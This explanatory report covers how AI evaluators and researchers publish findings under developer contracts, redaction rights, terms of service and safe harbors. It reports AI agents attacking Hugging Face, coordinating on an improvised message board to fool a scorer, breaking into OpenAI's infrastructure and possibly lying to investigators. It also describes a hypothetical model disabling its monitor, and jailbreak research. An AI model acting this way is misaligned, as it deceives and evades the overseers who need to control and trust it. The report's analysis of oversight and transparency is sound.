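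Developers hire some evaluators and invite others. A security firm hired to attack a new model normally sends its findings to the developer, which decides how much of them to put in the system card. METR, an invited evaluator, took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it expected from the start to publish. Invited evaluators sign contracts too, since few companies will open their internal systems to people who can publish whatever they find.

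### Access in exchange for control

An evaluator who tests a model through its public interface can learn a lot about what the model does for users, but little about how the developer uses and controls it internally. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. In return for access, evaluators promise to keep what they learn confidential, show the developer a draft, and let it remove some material before publication.

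*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why Anthropic wants these terms. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic doesn't want to publish this information, so it shares it with evaluators and has them tell the public what they conclude and why.

The developer's power over the draft can take several forms:

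- A right to comment lets the developer read the draft, point out errors and argue with the conclusions. The evaluator decides what to change.
- A right to redact on listed grounds lets the developer remove passages that fall into agreed categories, such as trade secrets or unfixed security holes. Everything else stays in.
- A right to block publication lets the developer stop the report from appearing at all.

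Suppose an evaluator's draft states that a model switched off its monitor in 12 of 200 test runs, using a flaw in a logging program. A developer with a right to comment could show that the evaluator had misread one run, and the evaluator would presumably correct the count to 11. A developer that could redact security details could also remove the name of the logging program, but not the count. If the developer could block publication, the public might never learn of any of these findings.

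Real contracts often fall between these categories. Some let the developer redact anything that is not already public. Nearly all the useful content in an embedded assessment is non-public, so a developer with this right could in principle redact almost the entire report. Readers' main protection is then the evaluator's right to publish a materiality statement, in which it says whether the redacted passages mattered to its conclusions.

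*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison works well for access but less well for publication. American bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but their agencies can order a bank to change its behavior. METR has no such power over developers. If it can't persuade a company in private, its main remaining source of influence is the public report, so it gives up more than a bank examiner does when it accepts limits on publication. Nuclear power may be a better model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant and publishes most of their reports, even though it can also shut a plant down.

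### The Hugging Face investigation

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 8 one agent set up a message board in a shared store of software packages, and within hours agents on it had worked out how to generate the secret codes meant to prove a successful hack. They expected the scorer to check how they got the codes, so they organized large projects to fool it. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day it discovered that a malicious dataset could make the company's servers expose unrelated files, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on those servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. Activity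 fell sharply on July 12, when many of the runs ended.

Wijk and colleagues originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, starting on the evening of July 29. After they raised questions about the data in drafts of their report, the company invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates of the first set. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Without this kind of check, a developer could shape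 the findings by choosing which transcripts to share, even if it redacted nothing.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that it often sided with the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

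The agreement limited them to seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed to their misbehavior. OpenAI asked for the last question. The others closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before the agreement. But the agreement left out several topics, including three from METR's own proposal:

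- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents (from METR's proposal)
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances (from METR's proposal)
- how training had produced the behavior, and how to correct it (from METR's proposal)
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

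OpenAI also chose the dates covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on June 26, a claim the investigators had no mandate to check. It also said that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13, which the investigators' transcripts supported. These dates left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.

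The German wiki episode fell outside the investigation's scope. Agents stopped posting on the wiki on June 22, four days before the window opened, and the question of a broader pattern was also excluded. The public had not yet heard of the wiki when the report came out on August 26, so readers of the main findings could easily have thought that the July message board was a one-off. But attentive readers had good reason to ask for more, because the investigators listed what they had left out and noted that several OpenAI researchers had described a general tendency among these models to improvise message boards since at least May.

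OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly braces. OpenAI also removed the details of the main model's training and use, part of one agent's name, and some figures about the transcripts.

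In the materiality statement on the first page, the investigators write that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Without this assurance, readers could only guess whether the worst findings were missing. But it covers only what was important to the investigators' own conclusions. Details of the main model's training, for example, may not have mattered much for working out what the agents did in July, but they would matter a great deal for understanding why the agents did it, which was out of scope. The statement also doesn't cover evidence that the investigators never received.

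Besides making redactions, Wijk and colleagues changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also admit that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Few evaluators disclose such influences, and the disclosure makes the report more believable, but it also suggests that evaluators who didn't need to be invited back might have written a somewhat different report.

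### Who set the terms

Two weeks after the report appeared, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) released his letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Citing the New York Times, Blumenthal wrote that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only one week. He asked the company to tell him by September 24 why it had limited the dates, whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested, and whether they had seen the complete logs. He also argued that the case showed the need to make audits mandatory, as a bill of his would do.

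The criticism is mostly fair. The agreed window was 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts came from the week of July 7. OpenAI picked the dates, added a question and held a nearly unlimited right to redact. The company's best defense is in the report itself, which gives OpenAI's reasons for the dates and describes the company as forthcoming. OpenAI had no obligation to let investigators in, but did so while its own staff were still working out what had happened. It also tripled the investigators' time on site when they found gaps in the data. These terms seem acceptable for an urgent, voluntary first investigation. They would be a poor permanent arrangement, because a developer that chooses the questions can steer evaluators away from its worst problems without redacting a finding.

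Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Some OpenAI employees may be more guarded now that the company has fired its technical contact for METR, which it did in October.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has worked with Anthropic for longer, and the terms have changed as METR's access has grown. In the early reviews, Anthropic wrote a report about the risks from its models, removed some passages for the public version, and let METR read both. For the October 2025 review, METR also received more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation, and commented on Anthropic's redactions. In its March review of the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions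 and shared a draft of an internal review.

These reviews gave the public an outside check on redactions, a check that California's SB 53 does not require. METR could compare the redacted and unredacted versions and report whether the cuts seemed reasonable. The withheld text could also inform later reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, drew on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of an earlier report.

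The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show that withheld material can change an expert's assessment. In a review dated October 20, METR wrote that examples missing from the public version had given it a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence suggested. In another, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

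*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of that report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false if the central estimate was right, but someone who read only that version could have thought the company was comfortably below two, when it was too close to two to be sure.

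Brinsa is less impressed by what METR could publish in its own, broader assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review, under the same terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could not describe some of the cuts clearly without revealing their contents. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

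Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company uses AI to speed up its research would help rivals do the same, and a faster race could make everyone less safe. But the same reason would justify removing almost any good evidence on this subject, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment on the question people may care about most. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts could have helped choose between them if they had seen the evidence.

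Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, makes a general case against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor normally checks specific claims against settled standards, and neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned to game it. Cotra believes that if experts keep the evidence to themselves, the field can't develop the standards that would make their verdicts trustworthy.

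METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR non-public information, including answers to a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR could publish without the companies' approval, more freedom than it had at OpenAI that summer. But the published report leaves out some supporting context and doesn't mark each omission, so a reader can't tell where the gaps are.

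The table compares the terms of these projects.

| Project | Non-public material METR used | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | Full and redacted drafts, plus answers in writing and conversation | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR commented on the redactions |
| Review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR judged the redactions on four criteria |
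| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Information from four developers, including questionnaire answers | METR did not need the developers' approval, but readers can't see every omission |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms; METR could state whether the redactions mattered |
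| Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could state whether its findings depended on it |

### How much should evaluators publish?

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public reporting:

1. Nothing. The evaluators report to the developer, and the public doesn't know that they were there. This protects secrets best and may persuade reluctant companies to take part, but puts no public pressure on them to fix anything.
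2. A statement that the review occurred, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. This can mislead if people take it as a sign that the company passed.
3. A summary report, which adds the main findings, the access that the evaluators had, the limitations and their recommendations. Readers can't examine the evidence, and a company may press to leave out embarrassing episodes, such as a near miss that hurt nobody but exposed an important weakness.
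4. A detailed report, which also gives the methods, the specific findings, the evidence behind them and the unresolved questions. It takes the most work to prepare and is the most likely to expose a secret.

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, the default schedule on which California's large developers report to the state about internal models. The developer should have a narrow right to redact, but the evaluators should keep editorial control and say whether any redactions affect their conclusions. The developer should then publish its own response, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

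They also discuss, without recommending it, an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might attract companies that would otherwise refuse to take part. But a company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad, and the public would then learn only the review's purpose and dates.

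Amodei has proposed limits on redaction. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. On paper, this right to redact is narrower than the one Anthropic held over METR's November assessment. In practice the difference may be small, because "commercially sensitive" is a broad category. It would cover the evidence about research speed that Anthropic removed, and a company could argue that it covers any finding that would drive away customers. A better rule would let a company redact commercially sensitive information only if a competitor could use it to build or improve its own models. That would still protect training methods, but a company could not hide evidence that its safeguards don't work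 merely because it might lose sales.

Anthropic has since put part of Amodei's plan into practice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the METR team equipment and workspace in its offices but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Altman also committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, though Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's arrangement as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

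The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. Charnock and colleagues draw on these to argue that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. An evaluator's pay or other rewards should never depend on what it finds. The investigation at OpenAI did well on payment, and METR disclosed the free credits. It is less clear that the investigators had full editorial control, because OpenAI could remove any non-public sentence, though it could not make them add or endorse one.

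Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to escalate a serious problem if the company does nothing about it. Evaluators would first tell a senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body. In exceptional cases, they would give a government agency a largely unredacted report. The contract would preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluators have. Companies may reject the government step while assessments are voluntary, which is partly why writing the terms into law would help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation.

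### Why the public should know that a review took place

If developers decide which reports come out, the public can get a false impression even when every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and 20 are adverse, meaning they find a serious problem. The developers allow publication of 25% of the adverse reviews and 90% of the favorable ones. These invented figures lead to the following results.

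| | Published | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Favorable | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Only 5 of the 77 published reviews are adverse (about 6%), compared with 15 of the 23 unpublished ones (about 65%). Someone who reads only the published reviews will think serious problems are about a third as common as they are. If people know that a review took place but its report never appeared, they should raise their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 65%.

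The public can treat a missing report as a warning only if it knows that a review took place. Suppose 23 models were reviewed but have no published report, 15 of those reviews were adverse, and another 300 models were never reviewed. If developers keep the existence of the reviews secret, the public sees 323 models without a report and can't tell which were reviewed. Only about 5% of them had an adverse review, so a missing report is hardly a warning. A short notice that a review took place would separate the 23 models from the other 300 without revealing any findings.

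Such notices would also give a developer with a favorable review a stronger reason to publish it, since people would otherwise suspect it was unfavorable. If every favorable review were published, the unpublished ones would all be adverse, and some companies with only mildly bad results might publish too. Economists call this process unraveling. It wouldn't work perfectly, because some reports stay private for legitimate security reasons, and a company that fears the notice might refuse to be reviewed. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect a good result. Regular reviews at fixed times would limit that choice.

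Medicine offers evidence of this problem. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals published about them. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the agency had judged only 51% positive. The researchers could work this out because the agency had a list of the trials.

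The AI evaluation group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test in December 2024. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had prevented the group from revealing OpenAI's role until around that time, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, but people judging the score were entitled to know about its access, and disclosing it would not have revealed any of the problems.

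### What government testers publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. They publish only some of their findings, in several formats.

AISI's first set of results, in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by colors. That November, the two institutes published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after its release. They published another in December, on OpenAI's o1. Both reports named the models, explained the tests and gave scores, and the one on Sonnet disclosed that testers could usually get around the safeguards with publicly known methods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, described general trends across more than 30 models, including how quickly abilities are growing,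 but did not identify which company's safeguards were weakest.

CAISI has also published critical reports about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones and that agents built on them were much easier to hijack. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own computers without an agreement. Government testers can publish bad news most freely about companies whose cooperation they don't need, so readers could mistake a skewed set of findings for a fair comparison.

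American officials are also bound by a law that doesn't apply to private evaluators, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authorization. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. In 2026 the Trump administration developed a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models, which could give officials access for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", but the public can't judge that unless the government or the company publishes the findings.

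Governments have not settled how much their evaluators should reveal. A discussion summary on UK AISI's website describes a tension between being open about methods and making it harder for others to reproduce dangerous abilities, and treats what to share as an open question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is more definite. It proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, publishing enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible. An institute that rejected this advice could still publish a yearly list of the released models it had tested, with the dates, so that people could see which ones had no report.

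## What independent researchers and users may publish

Most people who study AI models have no agreement with the developer beyond the standard terms that every customer accepts. Some don't need to accept even those terms. For instance, the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki worked from public web pages. But testing ChatGPT or Claude normally requires an account, and the company can attach conditions to it.

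### Who owns an output

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns whatever ChatGPT returns, as far as the law allows. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also transfer any rights in an output to the user. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover customers who send prompts from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). These terms treat outputs as the customer's confidential information, so the customer can publish them but Anthropic generally can't. Google promised in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) not to claim ownership of generated content.

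Clauses that give users ownership of a chatbot's answers may transfer little, because US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and often nobody will hold a copyright in an answer. The clauses still help users, since a company that has given up its rights can hardly accuse them of copying its property.

A user can normally post a model's ordinary answers, even embarrassing ones, without asking permission. OpenAI requires users to follow its Sharing & Publication Policy. In the 2022 version, OpenAI welcomed research into its models' weaknesses and did not require researchers to notify it before publishing.

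Privacy law may restrict publishing an output that contains private data, even if the user owns the output. In 2023, for example, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal real people's contact details by asking it to repeat one word forever. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also give users no rights in ChatGPT's speech and forbid distributing it as a standalone recording. A parent whose child heard the chatbot encourage self-harm could publish a transcript of the conversation, but posting the audio by itself would break the terms.

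The companies put more limits on how users obtain outputs than on where they post them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from jailbreaking a model (prompting it to ignore its safeguards) without the company's prior authorization. Google's general terms, as excerpted on ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, allow jailbreaking only within Google's own safety and bug testing programs.

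| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns an output | The user | The user, if they followed the terms | Google makes no claim to it |
| Getting around safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without authorization | Forbidden outside Google's testing programs |
| Training other models on outputs | Forbidden if they compete with OpenAI | Forbidden without authorization | Forbidden |

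Because Anthropic transfers its rights only to users who comply with its terms, someone who jailbreaks Claude may not own the output. The rules on training can also affect safety research. A university would need Anthropic's permission to train a small model to recognize Claude's deceptive answers, even if the new model could never compete with Claude.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids using Google's models to generate or distribute content that helps people get around safety filters. This could cover a paper that prints jailbreaks written by Gemini. Google may make exceptions for scientific work or where the public benefit is substantial, but a researcher can't be sure of getting one.

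OpenAI's consumer terms forbid collecting outputs automatically, and Anthropic's allow automated access only through the API or with permission. Someone who wants to run 10,000 prompts will therefore normally use the API. But the consumer app may add its own instructions and filters, so API results may not match what ordinary users see.

### Hidden reasoning

Users own what the service returns to them, which usually includes a summary of a model's reasoning but not the raw text. OpenAI's terms also forbid users from trying to discover the underlying components of its models or bypassing its protective measures. If a fragment of raw reasoning appeared in an answer by accident, the user could reasonably treat it as an output and publish it, but extracting the same fragment with a jailbreak would break the terms.

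OpenAI enforced this boundary strictly when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It emailed users who asked the model about its reasoning, telling them to stop or risk losing access to it. Some reported that merely using the phrase "reasoning trace" triggered a warning. Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty program for AI systems at Mozilla, received one of the emails and complained that the policy hindered legitimate safety testing.

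OpenAI wanted to protect itself from competitors and to monitor the model's reasoning without first training the model to make that reasoning presentable to users. These are sensible reasons for not displaying the reasoning, but weaker ones for threatening people who ask about it, since the company could have had the model decline. Outsiders who want to check the summaries' accuracy still have to depend on the developer or on an evaluator with access to the raw text, although some companies that publish their models' weights let anyone read the reasoning in full.

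### How terms of service restrain research

Suppose a graduate student wants to know how easily people can talk a chatbot into helping them stalk a former partner. The student has signed no confidentiality agreement and may criticize the company freely. But the experiment requires prompts designed to defeat the chatbot's safeguards, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict such prompts in their terms. The published paper would be good evidence that the student broke those terms.

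The most likely penalty is losing the account. OpenAI may suspend anyone who breaches its terms or whose use could harm OpenAI or anyone else, though the user can appeal. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or end their access. It can also end a commercial customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Losing access could disrupt a researcher's other projects that use the same model.

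*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced images from films. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

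This evidence is limited. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with their research, and they withheld most details to protect the researchers' identities. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it could understate the problem. They describe researchers choosing milder topics, studying models they could download instead of the ones most people use, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts.

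A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. A developer could sue for breach of contract, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court made hacking claims harder to win in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) by ruling that the law does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access. But companies still describe hostile testing as hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products by using deceptive prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles.

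A lawsuit over social media research shows how such a suit might go. In 2023, X, which now belongs to the same company as the AI developer xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It accused the nonprofit of collecting data in breach of X's terms of service, and sought millions of dollars for advertising it had lost after the group published critical reports. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A nonprofit that wins at first can still face years of legal fees, which many graduate students could not afford.

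### The proposal for two safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise both, because legal protection is little use to researchers who lose their accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue. It would treat the research as authorized under anti-hacking law, waive any terms that forbid it, and publicly confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sued the researcher. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would offer an appeal and reinstate wrongly suspended accounts, and it could not block research simply because the results might hurt the company.

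In return, researchers would have to limit testing to the agreed systems, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The safe harbors would leave some legal risks in place. A company can't waive criminal law or stop a third party from suing, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even as a test. The proposal also wouldn't give anybody access to unreleased models, since it concerns systems that are already public.

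The most important condition of the safe harbor proposed in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" is that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. When the paper was published, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this question in their policies for security research. Such a policy gives little protection to a researcher whose findings have just embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues would instead have researchers justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

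One objection is that judging people afterwards is too late if a supposed researcher has already obtained instructions for a weapon. This objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor, because a company that stops suspending suspicious accounts gives a criminal more time to keep trying. It is not very strong against the legal safe harbor, because the terms of service are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack, who would lose the protection anyway. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

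After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic's Usage Policy still requires prior authorization for jailbreaking. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes a later paper in which 34 authors repeated the call for safe harbors. They also urged governments to favor AI systems open to third-party evaluation when buying, which would give companies a financial reason to allow such evaluation.

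### The Copyright Office's refusal

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research but does not clearly cover testing for racial bias. In 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and supporters later broadened the request to other kinds of harmful output. The Justice Department supported this kind of research.

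The Librarian rejected the request in October 2024, following the Office's recommendation. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found too little evidence that Section 1201 was hindering it. Researchers had mostly complained about suspended accounts, usage limits and terms of service. These come from the company's control of its own service, so an exemption would not have removed them. The Office also doubted whether some of the techniques, such as clever prompting, counted as circumvention. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

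Researchers may not need the exemption that was refused, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may not circumvent an access control. The Office did not settle that question, and a court could find that it does. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. Another petition would be more persuasive with evidence that a developer had threatened someone under Section 1201 itself, but even a successful petition would not restore anyone's account.

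### HackerOne's safe harbor

HackerOne runs programs in which companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws, often for a reward. In 2026 it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises for AI testing that its customers can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, adopters agree to treat good-faith research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if a third party sues over authorized work. These promises are close to the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

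The promise covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer service chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and a tester finds a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal account details. The bank has promised not to sue the tester, but OpenAI has made no such promise and could still suspend an account the tester used to try the same prompt on ChatGPT.

HackerOne says companies widely adopted its 2022 safe harbor for ordinary software, but the launch coverage of the AI version named no adopters. Without a public list of adopters, researchers have to check each company's policy before they begin. The framework will matter much more if the large developers adopt it, because many other companies' products depend on their models.

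### Contracts that forbid publishing test results

Some software contracts let customers test a product but forbid them to publish the results. These bans are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish test results without its consent.

New York sued Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, over terms that forbade customers to publish reviews or disclose test results without the company's permission. The company had cited these terms to demand that a magazine retract an unfavorable review. In 2003 a state court ordered it to stop using the language. The ruling was fairly narrow. The company had presented the ban as part of certain "rules and regulations", and the court found that this could deceive customers into thinking that the law itself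 forbade them to publish. A ban that didn't give this impression might have survived.

The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop an individual from publishing a review or "performance assessment" of a product, or that penalize them for it. A customer who posts a chatbot's results on 500 questions would seem to be protected. But the Act protects individuals, so a company or university that buys access may not be covered. It also makes exceptions for trade secrets and other confidential information. And because it protects only the review, a company could still object to a jailbreak used in the test.

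Neither OpenAI's Terms of Use nor Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid customers to publish test results. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026) come closest to a ban. The April version, since replaced, forbade customers to disclose a preview product's outputs to any third party without written permission. A customer could perhaps have published a score, but not the answers that would let readers check it. Google exempted a list of models used through its API, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ban mainly affected less prominent products. Requiring testers to label the product as a preview would have addressed a company's reasonable worry that people will judge an unfinished product as if it were final.

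Anthropic's consumer terms contain a vaguer restriction, which bars users from conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". Anthropic probably did not write this to suppress criticism, and the 2016 Act would probably void it as applied to an individual's honest review. But a cautious user could easily read it as a warning not to post a conversation that embarrasses Anthropic. Anthropic could fix this by stating that the restriction doesn't cover honest reviews or research.

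### Researcher access programs

Developers also run programs that give selected people cheaper or deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic offer API credits to outside researchers, and Google has a similar program for academics. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 in credits for work on topics such as the responsible use of AI, while Anthropic's credits are for research on AI safety and alignment. These credit programs do not normally permit tests that the ordinary terms forbid. The ordinary terms do not give OpenAI or Anthropic a right to review a paper before publication.

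Programs that offer something more sensitive can come with more control over what participants publish, as the table shows.

| Program | Who qualifies | What they get | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | Researchers whose applications the company approves | Free use of models that are generally available | None under the ordinary terms |
| OpenAI's biology bug bounties, 2025 | Vetted experts | Permission to attack safeguards, and a reward of up to $25,000 | A confidentiality agreement covers prompts, outputs and findings |
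| Anthropic's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs | Approved users with a legitimate need | Fewer automatic blocks in their field | None in the Usage Policy |
| Google's Co-Scientist, April 2026 terms | Google Cloud customers | An AI system that proposes research ideas | Publication requires written agreement and a citation of Google's paper |

The biology bounties are the hardest to judge. OpenAI wanted participants to find a single prompt that would defeat its safeguards against questions about biological weapons. Almost nobody would want that prompt published before a fix, but the agreement also covers findings, so participants can't report that the safeguards failed.

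Google's Co-Scientist terms seem less justified. The permission requirement may be a formality for most customers, since an email is enough to record the agreement. But a scientist who found the system's suggestions useless would need Google's permission to publish a paper saying so.

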